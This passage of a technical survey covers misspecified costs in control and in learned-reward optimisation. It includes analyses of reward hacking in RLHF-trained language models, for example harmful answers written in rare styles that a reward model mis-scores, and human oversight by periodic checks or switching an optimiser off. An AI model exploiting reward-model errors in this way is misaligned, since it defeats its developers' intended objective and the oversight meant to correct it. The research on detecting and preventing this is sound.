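If the specified cost is quadratic and the true cost isn't, certainty equivalence can make a harmless error serious. Suppose a grid operator must schedule an amount a of power before knowing the next hour's demand x. Each unit of shortage costs 9 and each unit of excess costs 1. The error in the estimate x̂ is normally distributed with standard deviation s. But the designer specifies the cost (x − a)².

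Under the specified cost, the best schedule is a = x̂. The average shortage and the average excess are then both about 0.399s, so the true cost is 10 × 0.399s, or 3.99s. Scheduling slightly more power saves 9 per unit when there is a shortage and costs 1 per unit when there isn't, so it is worthwhile until the probability of a shortage falls to 10%, at a = x̂ + 1.28s. The average shortage is then 0.047s, the average excess is 1.329s, and the true cost is 1.755s. Acting on the estimate therefore costs 2.3 times the minimum, and would cost 15 times the minimum if each unit of shortage cost 99 instead of 9.

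If the operator knew the demand exactly, both costs would give a = x and the regret would be zero. The regret is about 2.23s, so it shrinks toward zero as the estimate improves. An engineer could therefore easily overlook the error in the cost when testing with excellent forecasts. With s = 0.05, the regret is 0.11 per hour, but if the forecasts later get worse and s rises to 2, the regret rises to 4.5 per hour.

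The estimator needs no correction. The same filter supplies x̂ and s, and the better schedule uses both. In the predict-then-optimise problems discussed earlier, the cost was linear in the unknown quantity, so the mean of that quantity was enough. Here the controller also needs the uncertainty of the estimate and, if the error isn't normal, the shape of its distribution. For an exponentially distributed error with standard deviation s, the best schedule is 1.30s above the mean if the long tail is towards high demand, but 0.89s above it if the tail is towards low demand.

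The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give other examples in which an action chosen for the mean has a cost almost three times the minimum. One has only two possible actions and a quantity that is usually −1 but occasionally very large. The quantity's mean is 0, a value it never takes.

Better estimation doesn't remove the loss when new disturbances keep arriving, because they can't be predicted from any thermometer reading. For the occupants who mind cold four times as much as heat, the best target is about 0.55 standard deviations above 20 °C if K stays at 0.618. The noisy thermometer raises the standard deviation of the temperature from 1.08 to 1.34 °C, so the best target rises from 20.59 to 20.73 °C. A thermostat that aims at 20 °C loses about 1.12 per step with the noisy thermometer and still loses about 0.73 with a perfect one.

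### Costs that change the estimator

All of these results assume that the objective is the expected sum of stage costs. Risk-sensitive control instead minimises the expected value of

exp[(μ/2) × total quadratic cost],

where a larger positive μ means a stronger aversion to risk. Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983), in *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index*, suggest that this can suit some applications better than a quadratic cost because it changes how large deviations count relative to small ones.

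The exponential of a sum is a product, so the exponential of the past cost multiplies that of the future cost. This gives more weight to possible histories with a higher past cost. Suppose the measurements leave two histories equally likely, one in which the room was on target a moment ago and one in which it was 2 °C off. With Q = 1 and μ = 0.5, their weights are e⁰ = 1 and e¹ = 2.72, so the controller should act as if the second history had a probability of 73%. If the designer mistakenly specifies Q = 2, that probability becomes 88%, so an error in the cost now affects what the controller should assume about the present state.

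In the continuous-time room with unit noises, the risk-sensitive filter's long-run gain is 1/√(1 − μQ). For μ = 0.1, the gain is 1.25 when Q = 3.6 and 2 when Q = 7.5, while the Kalman filter's gain is 1. The risk-sensitive filter also keeps pushing its estimate away from the target, so the estimate is more pessimistic than the mean of the belief. Bensoussan and van Schuppen show that the ordinary Kalman filter returns as μ goes to zero, or if the running cost puts no weight on the state.

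They conclude that separation fails in general. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, had reported that modified versions of separation and certainty equivalence still hold, with "a version of the Kalman filter" as the estimator. The two statements are compatible because Whittle's modified theorems allow the filter to depend on the cost, which means a misspecified cost can also affect the estimates.

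Risk sensitivity also makes the action depend on the amount of noise. In an example from the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility*, a controller chooses a manoeuvre u to cancel a displacement x, but the result is subject to a random error w. When both weights are 1, the cost is ½[u² + (x − u + w)²]. An ordinary controller chooses u = x/2 for any amount of noise. If w has variance 0.5 and the risk parameter is 1, the risk-sensitive controller chooses u = 2x/3.

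Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, find a similar structure for a decision maker who doesn't trust the model and prepares for the worst model close to it. The optimisation step is the same as in Simon's and Theil's theorem, but the forecasts come from a model that shifts probability towards outcomes that are costly under the specified cost function. If that function is wrong, the decision maker prepares for the wrong outcomes.

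H-infinity control assumes no distribution for the disturbances. It looks for a controller that keeps the total quadratic cost below γ² times the total energy of the disturbances, whatever they are. *State-space solutions to standard H_2 and H_∞ control problems* (1988) derives such a controller from two Riccati equations and compares its structure to the separation in LQG. But the cost appears in the filter's equation as well as the controller's. According to the later paper *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems*, such a controller exists if and only if both equations have positive-definite stabilising solutions and the largest eigenvalue (in magnitude) of their product is below γ².

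For the continuous-time room with R = 1 and γ² = 10, the controller solution is √(Q/0.9) and the filter solution is 1/√(1 − 0.1Q). They solve the equations of risk-sensitive control with μ = 1/γ². The product of the two solutions is 2.5 when Q = 3.6, 5.8 when Q = 7.5, and 10 when Q = 9. A designer who specifies Q = 7.5 therefore gets a controller with a guarantee, but if the true weight is 10, no controller can give the same guarantee for the true cost.

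### Controllers that don't share information

Separation can also fail when the cost is quadratic and correct. Hans Witsenhausen published the standard counterexample in 1968. A first controller observes a state x₀ exactly and moves it to x₁ = x₀ + u₀. A second controller observes only y = x₁ + v, where v is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and chooses u₁ to bring the state close to zero. The cost is

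k²u₀² + (x₁ − u₁)².

The dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, so one might expect the best rules to be linear.

Suppose x₀ has mean zero and standard deviation 5, and k² = 0.04. The best pair of linear rules has an expected cost of 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive x₀ to 5 and every negative x₀ to −5, the second controller can distinguish the two values almost without error, because they are ten noise standard deviations apart. The expected cost falls to 0.40, nearly all of which comes from the first controller's moves.

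In Witsenhausen's problem, the first controller's input serves partly as a message. This would be pointless in ordinary LQG, because the controller remembers everything it has measured. Ho (2008) writes in *Review of The Witsenhausen problem* that the result was a complete surprise at the time. Ho adds that the best rule was unknown and that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

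An error in the cost weights can now lead to the wrong estimator. If the first controller uses the two-value rule, the second should estimate x₁ as 5 tanh(5y), which is almost always close to 5 or −5. If the first controller uses the best linear rule, the second should estimate x₁ as about 0.96y. When k² is 0.1 instead of 0.04, the two-value rule has a cost of 1.01, more than the best linear rules, so at least one controller should change its rule. A designer with the wrong k² may therefore give the second controller the wrong estimator, even though k² only weights the first controller's effort. This can happen in systems with several controllers, or with one that forgets its past measurements, but not with a single thermostat that remembers all of them.

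### Doyle's counterexample

The separation theorem concerns optimality, but a similar result holds for stability. When the model is right, the estimation error evolves independently of the input, so the eigenvalues of the whole closed loop are those of the LQR loop and those of the filter. Wrong weights therefore still give a stable loop under the conditions described earlier, provided the filter is stable too.

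LQR guarantees gain and phase margins at the actuator, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margins are guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

The example has two states, one input and one measurement. With semicolons between the rows of a matrix, it is

ẋ = [1 1; 0 1]x + [0; 1]u + [1; 1]w,  y = [1 0]x + v,

where w has intensity σ and v has intensity 1. The cost weights are Q = q[1 1; 1 1] and R = 1. The solutions of the two Riccati equations have the same form. The controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂) with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter applies the gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ) to both states.

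Now suppose the actuator delivers m times the intended input, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The closed loop has a characteristic polynomial of degree four, and stability requires all its coefficients to be positive. The last two are

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df  and  1 + (1 − m)df.

The second coefficient is positive only if m < 1 + 1/(df). As the state weight q or the noise level σ grows, df grows, and the tolerance for extra gain shrinks towards zero. The first coefficient limits how much gain the actuator can lose, and this tolerance also goes to zero when q and σ grow together.

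For q = σ = 1, the product df is about 17.9. The loop is stable for m between 0.92 and 1.06, so an actuator that delivers 6% too much makes it unstable. The loop tolerates a phase lag of 9° but a phase lead of only 3.4°. With both states measured, the same weights would allow any m above 0.47 and a phase lag of almost 62°. Small values of q and σ don't help much, because d and f are always above 4, so an actuator that delivers 6.25% too much always makes the loop unstable.

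Experience with LQR could easily mislead a designer tuning Q, because increasing q in this example makes the loop more tolerant of lost gain with full measurements but less tolerant of extra gain with the filter. Doyle says that control engineers had often treated a smaller control weight or a larger assumed noise as an informal way to improve sensitivity, and here both have the opposite effect. He also says that similar examples are easy to construct for stable systems.

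The filter causes the problem because it predicts the effect of each input using the nominal gain. When m isn't 1, every input adds an error to the estimate, and the controller acts on that error. Doyle suggested giving up some of the filter's accuracy by designing it for fictitious noise. The table shows the effect in the example for q = 1.

| Source of the state | Stable range of m | Phase lag tolerated |
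|---|---|---|
| Both states measured | above 0.47 | 62° |
| Filter for noise on both states, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° |
| Filter for noise at the actuator only, intensity 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° |
| Filter for noise at the actuator only, intensity 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° |
| Filter for noise at the actuator only, intensity 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61° |

A filter designed for heavy noise at the actuator, where the input enters, gives little weight to its prediction of the input's effect and relies on the measurements instead. The margins then approach those of LQR. Raising the noise intensity σ in Doyle's original design, where the same noise enters both states, doesn't recover them. With q = 1 and σ = 10¹², the loop becomes unstable if the actuator delivers about 0.00002% more than commanded.

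Recovering the margins makes the filter pass on much more measurement noise. With an assumed intensity of 10⁶, its gains are about 47 and 1,046, compared with 4.2 for both states in Doyle's design. If the real noise is as Doyle specified, the controller is no longer optimal even for the specified cost.

The limit 1 + 1/(df) also shows that designers can't check the robustness of the estimator and the controller separately. The weights determine f and the noise statistics determine d, but the tolerance depends on the product df. An estimator that works safely with one choice of Q and R may leave almost no margin after the weights change, even if the new weights are closer to the true cost. The same applies to a predictive controller with a quadratic cost and a Kalman filter, since it behaves like LQG whenever its constraints are inactive and its terminal cost is the LQR value function. Doyle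 concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design. They can do this without knowing the true cost, but they have to repeat the test each time they correct the specified cost.

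## Costs that are accurate on the data but wrong elsewhere

The regret bounds so far assume a limit on the specified cost's error in every state, on the slope of that error, or on the ratio between the specified and true costs. A designer who fits a cost function to data usually knows only that the error is small on average over the situations in the data. Those situations come from a reference policy, such as the habits of a plant's current operators, and the optimised policy will behave differently.

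Suppose there are two actions. Action A has a true cost of 1 and a specified cost of 1. Action B has a true cost of 100 but a specified cost of 0. The reference policy takes B once in 10,000 steps, so the mean error on its data is 0.01. The optimiser takes B at every step because B has the lower specified cost, which gives a regret of 99 per step. The bound for errors that are small everywhere still holds, but it uses the maximum error, which is 100, rather than the mean error of 0.01.

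Testing on more data of the same kind may not reveal this. A sample of 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no B, in which case the specified cost looks perfect. The direction of the error also matters, because minimisation favours actions whose cost the designer has understated. If B's true cost were 0 and its specified cost were 100, the mean error would again be 0.01, but the optimiser would choose A and lose only 1.

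### When a low test error is enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls it an error-regret mismatch when a learned reward has low error on the data distribution but its optimal policy has large regret. Error is measured as a fraction of the true reward's range, and regret as a fraction of the range of attainable returns, so the worst policy has a regret of 1. For given limits ε and L, a data distribution is safe if every reward function with a mean error of at most ε leads to a regret below L.

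They prove that a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret, provided that the data give every state and action a positive probability. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper states how low is sufficient:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (attainable range of totals / range of single-step rewards) × D_min × L,

where D_min is the probability of the rarest state and action in the data. In the two-action example the ranges and the factor 1 − γ cancel. To rule out the worst policy (L = 1), ε must be below 0.0001/√2, which corresponds to a mean cost error of 0.0070. The optimiser in fact starts to prefer B when the mean error reaches 0.0099. That is √2 times the threshold, and Fluri and colleagues show that their condition is never too strict by more than this factor.

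The condition is hard to meet because D_min, the probability of the rarest state-action pair, is usually very small. With a million pairs, it is at most one in a million, and in most problems it is far lower.

If ε is fixed in advance, the guarantee fails for many data distributions. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and the states and actions it visits make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward function can be far too high on those states and actions and correct everywhere else, which makes the bad policy optimal while the mean error stays within ε. With enough bad policies, the guarantee fails for every data distribution. For example, if 100 bad policies visit entirely different states and actions, those visited by at least one of the policies make up 1% of the data or less, so a mean error within 1% does not rule out a regret of L or more.

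Fluri gives the example of a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train a language model to maximise the reward it assigns. The reward model may learn to penalise harmful answers in ordinary English, but a harmful answer can also be written in countless unusual styles, for instance with a cat emoji in place of every space. Each style is so rare in the data that a wrong reward for it barely affects the test error.

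Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues find that the problem remains, though under different conditions. If the reference policy can still be improved under the penalised true objective, a low enough error guarantees a result better than the reference. For any fixed error, however, optimisation can still select a nearly worst policy if the data cover a worst policy's actions thinly enough. The coverage must be thinner than without the penalty by a factor 1 + C, where C depends on the penalty, because the error in the reward must also outweigh the penalty.

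These are worst-case results. They show whether a harmful reward function exists within the error limit, but not how likely a learning algorithm is to find it. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how many failures in practice are caused by such reward functions.

### How much the error can grow

A limit on how far the new policy moves from the reference can replace the missing information about rare actions. Let μ and ν be the occupancy measures of the reference policy and the new policy, scaled to add up to 1, so that μ(x) is the reference policy's share of time on the pair x of state and action. Let e(x) = c(x) − ĉ(x) be the amount by which the specified cost understates the true one, with mean ē under the reference policy. Changing the policy changes the average error by

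Σ νe − Σ μe = Σ μ (ν/μ − 1)(e − ē).

Subtracting ē makes no difference, because ν/μ − 1 averages to zero under μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Therefore

change in average error ≤ √(χ² × Var(e)), with χ² = Σ μ(ν/μ − 1)² = Σ ν²/μ − 1.

Here Var(e) is the variance of the error under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is zero when the two policies behave identically, and large when the new policy often does what the reference rarely does.

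In the example, always taking B gives χ² = 9,999, and Var(e) is 0.9999. The bound is therefore 99.99, which equals the rise in average error from 0.01 to 100. With two actions, the bound is exact whenever the new policy shifts towards the action whose cost is understated more. With more actions, it is exact only if the new policy shifts probability in proportion to the error.

The change in true cost equals the change in specified cost plus the change in average error. A new policy is therefore certain to beat the reference if it lowers the specified cost by more than √(χ² × Var(e)). A designer who has an upper limit on Var(e) can also minimise the specified cost plus this square root. In the example, always taking B then scores 0 + 99.99 and always taking A scores 1 + 0.01, so the optimiser chooses A.

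Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this rule, known as pessimism, for problems in which an action doesn't affect later situations. Their bound on regret is

2s√(C − 1),

where s is the root mean square error on the data, after removing any part that is the same for all actions. The coverage coefficient C is one divided by the reference policy's probability of an action, averaged over situations. For pessimism, the action in question is the truly best one. For plain minimisation, C has to cover every action that some candidate reward function would rank first. In the example, pessimism has a guaranteed regret of at most 0.02, and plain minimisation only of at most 200. The catch is that pessimism requires the reference policy's probabilities and a reliable limit on s, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to obtain.

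One might hope that a cleverer learning algorithm could avoid the dependence on coverage. Lee and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, none can. For any algorithm there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least

(1/48) × [√(Cε) + R_max √(C log₂|F| / N)].

In this formula, ε is the mean squared error of the best of the |F| candidate reward functions, N is the number of labelled actions and R_max is the largest reward. More data reduces the second term but not the first. The theorem covers only ε up to R_max²/(32C), so with rewards up to 100 the first term never exceeds about 0.37. The theorem is useful because it shows that the factor √C is inherent in the problem and not just a result of the Cauchy–Schwarz argument.

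### Quantilizers and best-of-N

A simpler restriction caps the ratio ν/μ directly. The quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the reference policy's actions by specified cost and samples from the best fraction q in proportion to their reference probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so the average of any nonnegative quantity grows by at most a factor of 1/q.

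Applied to the true cost, this bounds the new cost by 1/q times the old one. The bound is usually more useful when applied to the understatement, meaning e where it is positive and zero elsewhere:

true cost ≤ specified cost + (mean understatement on the data)/q.

Unlike the guarantees for exact optimisation, this one needs only a small average error.

We can see what a quantilizer gains by adding an action C that costs 11 under both cost functions. The reference policy takes B on one step in 10,000 and splits the remaining steps equally between A and C. The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the next part explains.

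| Fraction q | Chance of B | Specified cost | True cost | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 0.0001 | 6.00 | 6.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 10.9 | 101 | 1.22 |
| 0.0001 (exact optimiser) | 1 | 0 | 100 | 9,999 | 9.21 |

With q = 0.5, the quantilizer avoids C and achieves almost all of the possible saving. In every row after the first, the true cost equals the bound because B's probability grows by the full factor of 1/q.

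The cap applies to each choice the quantilizer makes. If it picks one action at a time for ten steps with q = 0.1, a sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep the guarantee for a whole run, the quantilizer has to rank complete plans.

Best-of-N selection, a common method with a similar cap, draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the lowest specified cost. It selects an answer x with probability at most Nμ(x), because x must be among the N drawn, so the quantilizer bound holds with N in place of 1/q. In the example, best-of-100 selects B about 1% of the time, while best-of-10,000 selects it 63% of the time.

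Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret of best-of-N by

E(√Ĉ + √C\*) + 2R_max √(½ ln(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/N)).

E is the largest error of the specified reward. Ĉ is one divided by the reference probability of the answer that is best under the specified reward, and C\* is the same quantity for the true reward. The second term falls as N grows, since best-of-N gets closer to exact optimisation. But the first term is never below 2E, which is already the bound for an exact optimiser, because Ĉ and C\* are at least 1. In the example, the first term exceeds 10,000, although no policy can have a regret above 99. The quantilizer argument gives a much better guarantee for moderate N. With N = 100, the true cost is at most 1 above the specified cost.

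Aminian and colleagues also study a soft version that picks one of the N answers at random, favouring those with high specified reward. Its bound replaces E with a kind of average error, which can be much smaller, and adds a term for the weaker selection. In their experiment, a small language model generated the answers and another language model's judgement stood in for the true reward. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large N, and soft selection reduced the drop. They also report a result by Huang and colleagues (2025), who show that best-of-N performance falls at large N for any fixed error in the reward model and propose a remedy based on χ².

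### Why a Kullback–Leibler penalty can fail

RLHF normally penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ ν ln(ν/μ), instead of χ². Minimising the specified cost ĉ plus KL/β gives a policy that takes each action x with probability proportional to μ(x)exp(−βĉ(x)). A larger β means a weaker penalty.

The logarithm makes this penalty insensitive to rare actions. Between q = 0.5 and q = 0.001 in the table, the true cost rises more than tenfold and χ² a hundredfold, but KL rises only from 0.69 to 1.22. When only A and B are available, the penalised policy multiplies the odds of B by e^β, so B stays rare until β approaches ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If B's specified cost were −99, it would be 100 below A's instead of 1 below, and a β of 0.092 would make B as likely as A. Rarity gives little protection, because making B a million times rarer raises the threshold only from 9.2 to 23.

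The penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Kwa and colleagues examined this case in 2024. As an example, suppose that true costs lie between 0 and 1, and that under the reference policy the specified cost understates the true cost by more than t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. A new policy follows the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks actions whose cost is understated by more than a million. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.034, and its specified cost is lower by about 1,000 or more, but its true cost differs by at most 0.001.

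Moving the threshold beyond a million increases the specified saving faster than the divergence, so the penalised problem has no minimum for any β. In this case the policy is about as good as the reference, but all of its apparent improvement is error in the specified cost.

The χ² divergence of the same policy is about 10¹², so a χ² penalty would rule it out. The variance of the error is 0.75, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any policy with χ² of at most 1 can raise the average error by at most √0.75, or about 0.87. But if the probability fell only as 1/t², the variance would be infinite and this bound would be useless.

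A KL penalty is enough when the error has light tails. If the error is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise its average by more than σ√(2KL). With the same variance of 0.75 and a divergence of 0.034, this limit is about 0.22 instead of 1,000. If the true cost is also normal and independent of the error, the penalised policy lowers the true cost by β times the true cost's variance, so weakening the penalty keeps lowering the true cost. When the two variances are equal, the true cost falls by half as much as the specified cost.

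A language model that writes answers of limited length has finitely many possible outputs, so the error in the specified cost has a maximum and the penalised problem always has a minimum. But a large maximum error can do nearly as much harm as an unbounded one, as the version of the example with a specified cost of −99 shows.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, give bounds for an algorithm that learns the reward while acting. The candidate reward functions may all be wrong, but the best of them is within ζ of the truth for every situation and action. In problems with one action per round, the regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

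β × [d × log(|F|T/δ) + Tζ²],

with probability 1 − δ, where |F| is the number of candidates and d measures how hard they are to tell apart. When each round consists of H steps, the misspecification term becomes βH³Tζ². The loss per round from misspecification is proportional to ζ² because the KL term gives the problem curvature, as in the curvature bound for smooth costs. This regret counts the penalty as part of the objective, so it leaves out whatever the penalty itself costs the designer. The bound also assumes errors that are small everywhere. Hong and colleagues say that KL regularisation can fail under heavy-tailed errors and leave that case to future work.

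### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the reference policy, which it calls the base policy. A specified reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visits.

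With only A and B, the specified cost is lower for B than for A, but the true cost is higher. The correlation is therefore −1, so the specified cost isn't a proxy in this sense, even though its mean error is 0.01. Adding the high-cost action C raises the correlation to 0.98, but minimising the specified cost still raises the true cost from 6 to 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising the proxy minus a penalty based on χ² gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation requires less of the penalty. A bound of this kind follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz argument. Let r be the correlation, σ_c and σ_ĉ the standard deviations of the two costs under the base policy, and S the specified saving. The best straight-line prediction of c from ĉ has slope rσ_c/σ_ĉ and leaves an error with variance (1 − r²)σ_c². Applying the inequality to that error gives

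true saving ≥ σ_c × [rS/σ_ĉ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

For the policy that always takes A, χ² is 1, and the bound guarantees that the true cost falls by at least 4.0. It actually falls by 5.0. For the policy that always takes B, the bound allows the true cost to rise by up to 94, and it does rise by 94.

The penalty in this theory compares occupancy measures, whereas standard RLHF compares the probabilities of actions. The difference matters when the effects of small changes in action accumulate. Suppose a vehicle permanently leaves the road with probability 0.1% at each step under the base policy and 1% under the new one. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is only 0.014 at each step, but after 100 steps the probability that the vehicle is off the road is 63% instead of 10%.

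Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true objective is low total commute time, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. When they optimised the proxy without a penalty, the correlation between proxy and true reward broke down in all four settings, and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

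Penalising the divergence between occupancy measures prevented reward hacking and improved on the base policy in every setting. Penalising the divergence between action probabilities was hard to tune in some settings, because a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking left little room for improvement. The χ² penalty was less sensitive than KL to the choice of strength and often reached a higher true reward. Occupancy measures cannot be computed exactly in settings this large, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained an additional network to estimate the divergence.

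To choose the strength from the theory, the designer also has to estimate the correlation from samples of the true reward. In the example with three actions, a sample of 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no B. In that case, the measured correlation is exactly 1, and the formula appears to allow unlimited optimisation.

### Where to collect the labels

A designer who can afford some expert judgements of the true cost can instead choose where to spend them. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a developer who asks experts to label n outputs, corrects the specified reward with these labels and then optimises it with a KL penalty. They prove that

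regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × Var(remaining error),

where the variance refers to the distribution of the labelled outputs, and regret again includes the penalty. The coverage factor compares the labelled outputs with the policies that lie between the optimum for the corrected reward and the optimum for the true one. It is the largest factor by which any of these policies makes an output more likely. For A and B with β = 1, no corrections and the reference policy as the source of labels, the bound is 1.36 and the actual regret 0.027.

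They calculate how many labels are needed in a model much like the example. The reference policy almost always gives a good output, but with total probability ε it gives one of K bad outputs, and the specified reward is too high for all of them. Each label corrects the reward of only one output. If K = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, and experts label outputs of the reference policy, at least a dozen bad outputs remain uncorrected with 95% probability even after 18 million labels. A strong enough optimiser will concentrate on those outputs.

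Envelope sampling instead draws outputs in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible reward function would give them after optimisation. In practice, the developer optimises the uncorrected reward, samples from the resulting model and keeps the less likely outputs more often. About 20,000 labels are then enough to find all 1,000 bad outputs with 95% probability. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, correcting the reward with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with samples from the original model did not.

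The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the specified one, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say a developer typically can't verify. It also requires that bad outputs can be inspected before they have consequences. An expert can catch a wrong clinical note before it reaches a patient, but in a chemical plant without a trustworthy simulator, the operator can learn that B costs 100 only by incurring that cost.

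## Omitted quantities and the effect of stronger optimisation

A specified cost can also be wrong because the designer left out something that matters. More data of the same kind won't fix this if the cost function has no term for the missing quantity. A weak optimiser may still do some good with such a cost where a stronger one would do harm.

### When an omitted quantity competes for resources

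In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much harm an omission can do. They describe the world by L attributes and measure outcomes by utility, the negative of cost. Their argument has four premises.

1. True utility rises with every attribute.
2. The specified utility depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those.
3. Resources are limited. The attributes must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute, so once the limit binds, more of one attribute means less of another.
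4. The optimiser raises the specified utility as far as the limit allows.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the optimiser could lower one further, use the freed resources for an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher.

That outcome may be tolerable, since the lowest possible value may not be very bad. Unlimited harm also requires that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with a true utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation then drives true utility down to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall below a threshold that depends on u. They also prove a converse, that without the condition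 on these sets the result fails for some incomplete utility.

The proof extends the argument about the final state. Among the feasible states with a true utility of at least u, one has the highest specified utility. Slightly reducing the omitted attribute in that state and using the freed resources elsewhere raises the specified utility further, so an optimiser that fully maximises specified utility must end in a state with a true utility below u.

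Suppose an optimiser splits a budget of 2 between two goods, x₁ and x₂, and its specified utility is ln x₁. It starts at x₁ = 0.5 and moves spending from the second good to the first. The last two columns show two possible true utilities.

| x₁ | x₂ | Specified: ln x₁ | True: ln x₁ + ln x₂ | True: √x₁ + √x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.69 | −0.29 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | −0.29 | 1.93 |
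| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | −1.66 | 1.69 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −3.92 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 | −∞ | 1.41 |

The optimiser raises true utility at first because the first good is scarce. Beyond x₁ = 1 it lowers true utility, and with logarithms the loss has no limit. As x₁ goes from 1.9 to 1.99, the specified utility rises by 0.05 while the true utility falls by 2.26.

With square-root utility, the loss reaches at most 29% of the best attainable utility. Both true utilities have diminishing returns and the budget is the same in both cases, so the only important difference is how much harm it does to lose the last of the second good. The theorem covers the logarithmic case if we take ln x₁ and ln x₂ as the attributes, because ln x₂ can fall without limit. If a law guaranteed at least 0.01 of the second good, the logarithmic utility would never fall below −3.92.

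Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but specifies only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. In their simulation true utility rises, levels off and then falls, ending below its starting value whichever two attributes the designer specifies. But the loss is again limited to 29%. The optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each specified attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, while the best possible total is 20. The limit on the sum of squares prevents any attribute from becoming very negative, whereas the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources.

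Another reason to doubt that an omission will usually be ruinous is that an omitted quantity need not compete with the specified ones. Heating a room may also dry its walls, so a thermostat that ignores damp can still reduce it. The third premise allows such joint gains only while some resources are unused.

The theorem also requires that the omitted attribute have zero weight. If the specified utility is ln x₁ + w ln x₂, the optimiser stops at x₂ = 2w/(1 + w). The true utility is then −0.12 for w = 0.5, −1.11 for w = 0.1 and −3.24 for w = 0.01. A small weight therefore makes the loss finite, as it did for the unstable state omitted from the cost. But a weight of one millionth was enough for nearly optimal control in that case, whereas a weight of 0.01 here leaves only 0.02 of the second good.

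### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that relax the assumptions of a fixed objective and an unrestricted optimiser. One is to make the optimiser hold every omitted attribute constant. If the specified utility is the true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their current values, any gain in specified utility is then also a gain in true utility. In the example with two goods, this constraint prevents any improvement because the whole budget is already in use. With more goods, the optimiser could still redistribute spending among the goods in the objective. The remedy is difficult in practice because the optimiser must leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

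Another remedy is for a person to check the world at regular intervals and either replace the specified utility or switch the optimiser off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the optimiser could destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a specified one before the first check. The strategy with the best worst case is therefore to switch the optimiser off immediately. To avoid this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only to increase specified ones.

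The person should then specify the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the true utility gained per unit of resource. Close enough to the current state, any increase in the specified utility also increases the true utility. In the logarithmic example, the sensitivities at the start are 1/0.5 = 2 for the first good and 1/1.5 = 0.67 for the second, so the person specifies the first good until the sensitivities are equal at x₁ = 1. If the optimiser moves 0.1 of the budget per minute, a person who checks after 5 minutes finds the best possible state. After 10 minutes the state is no better than at the start, and after 15 minutes none of the second good is left.

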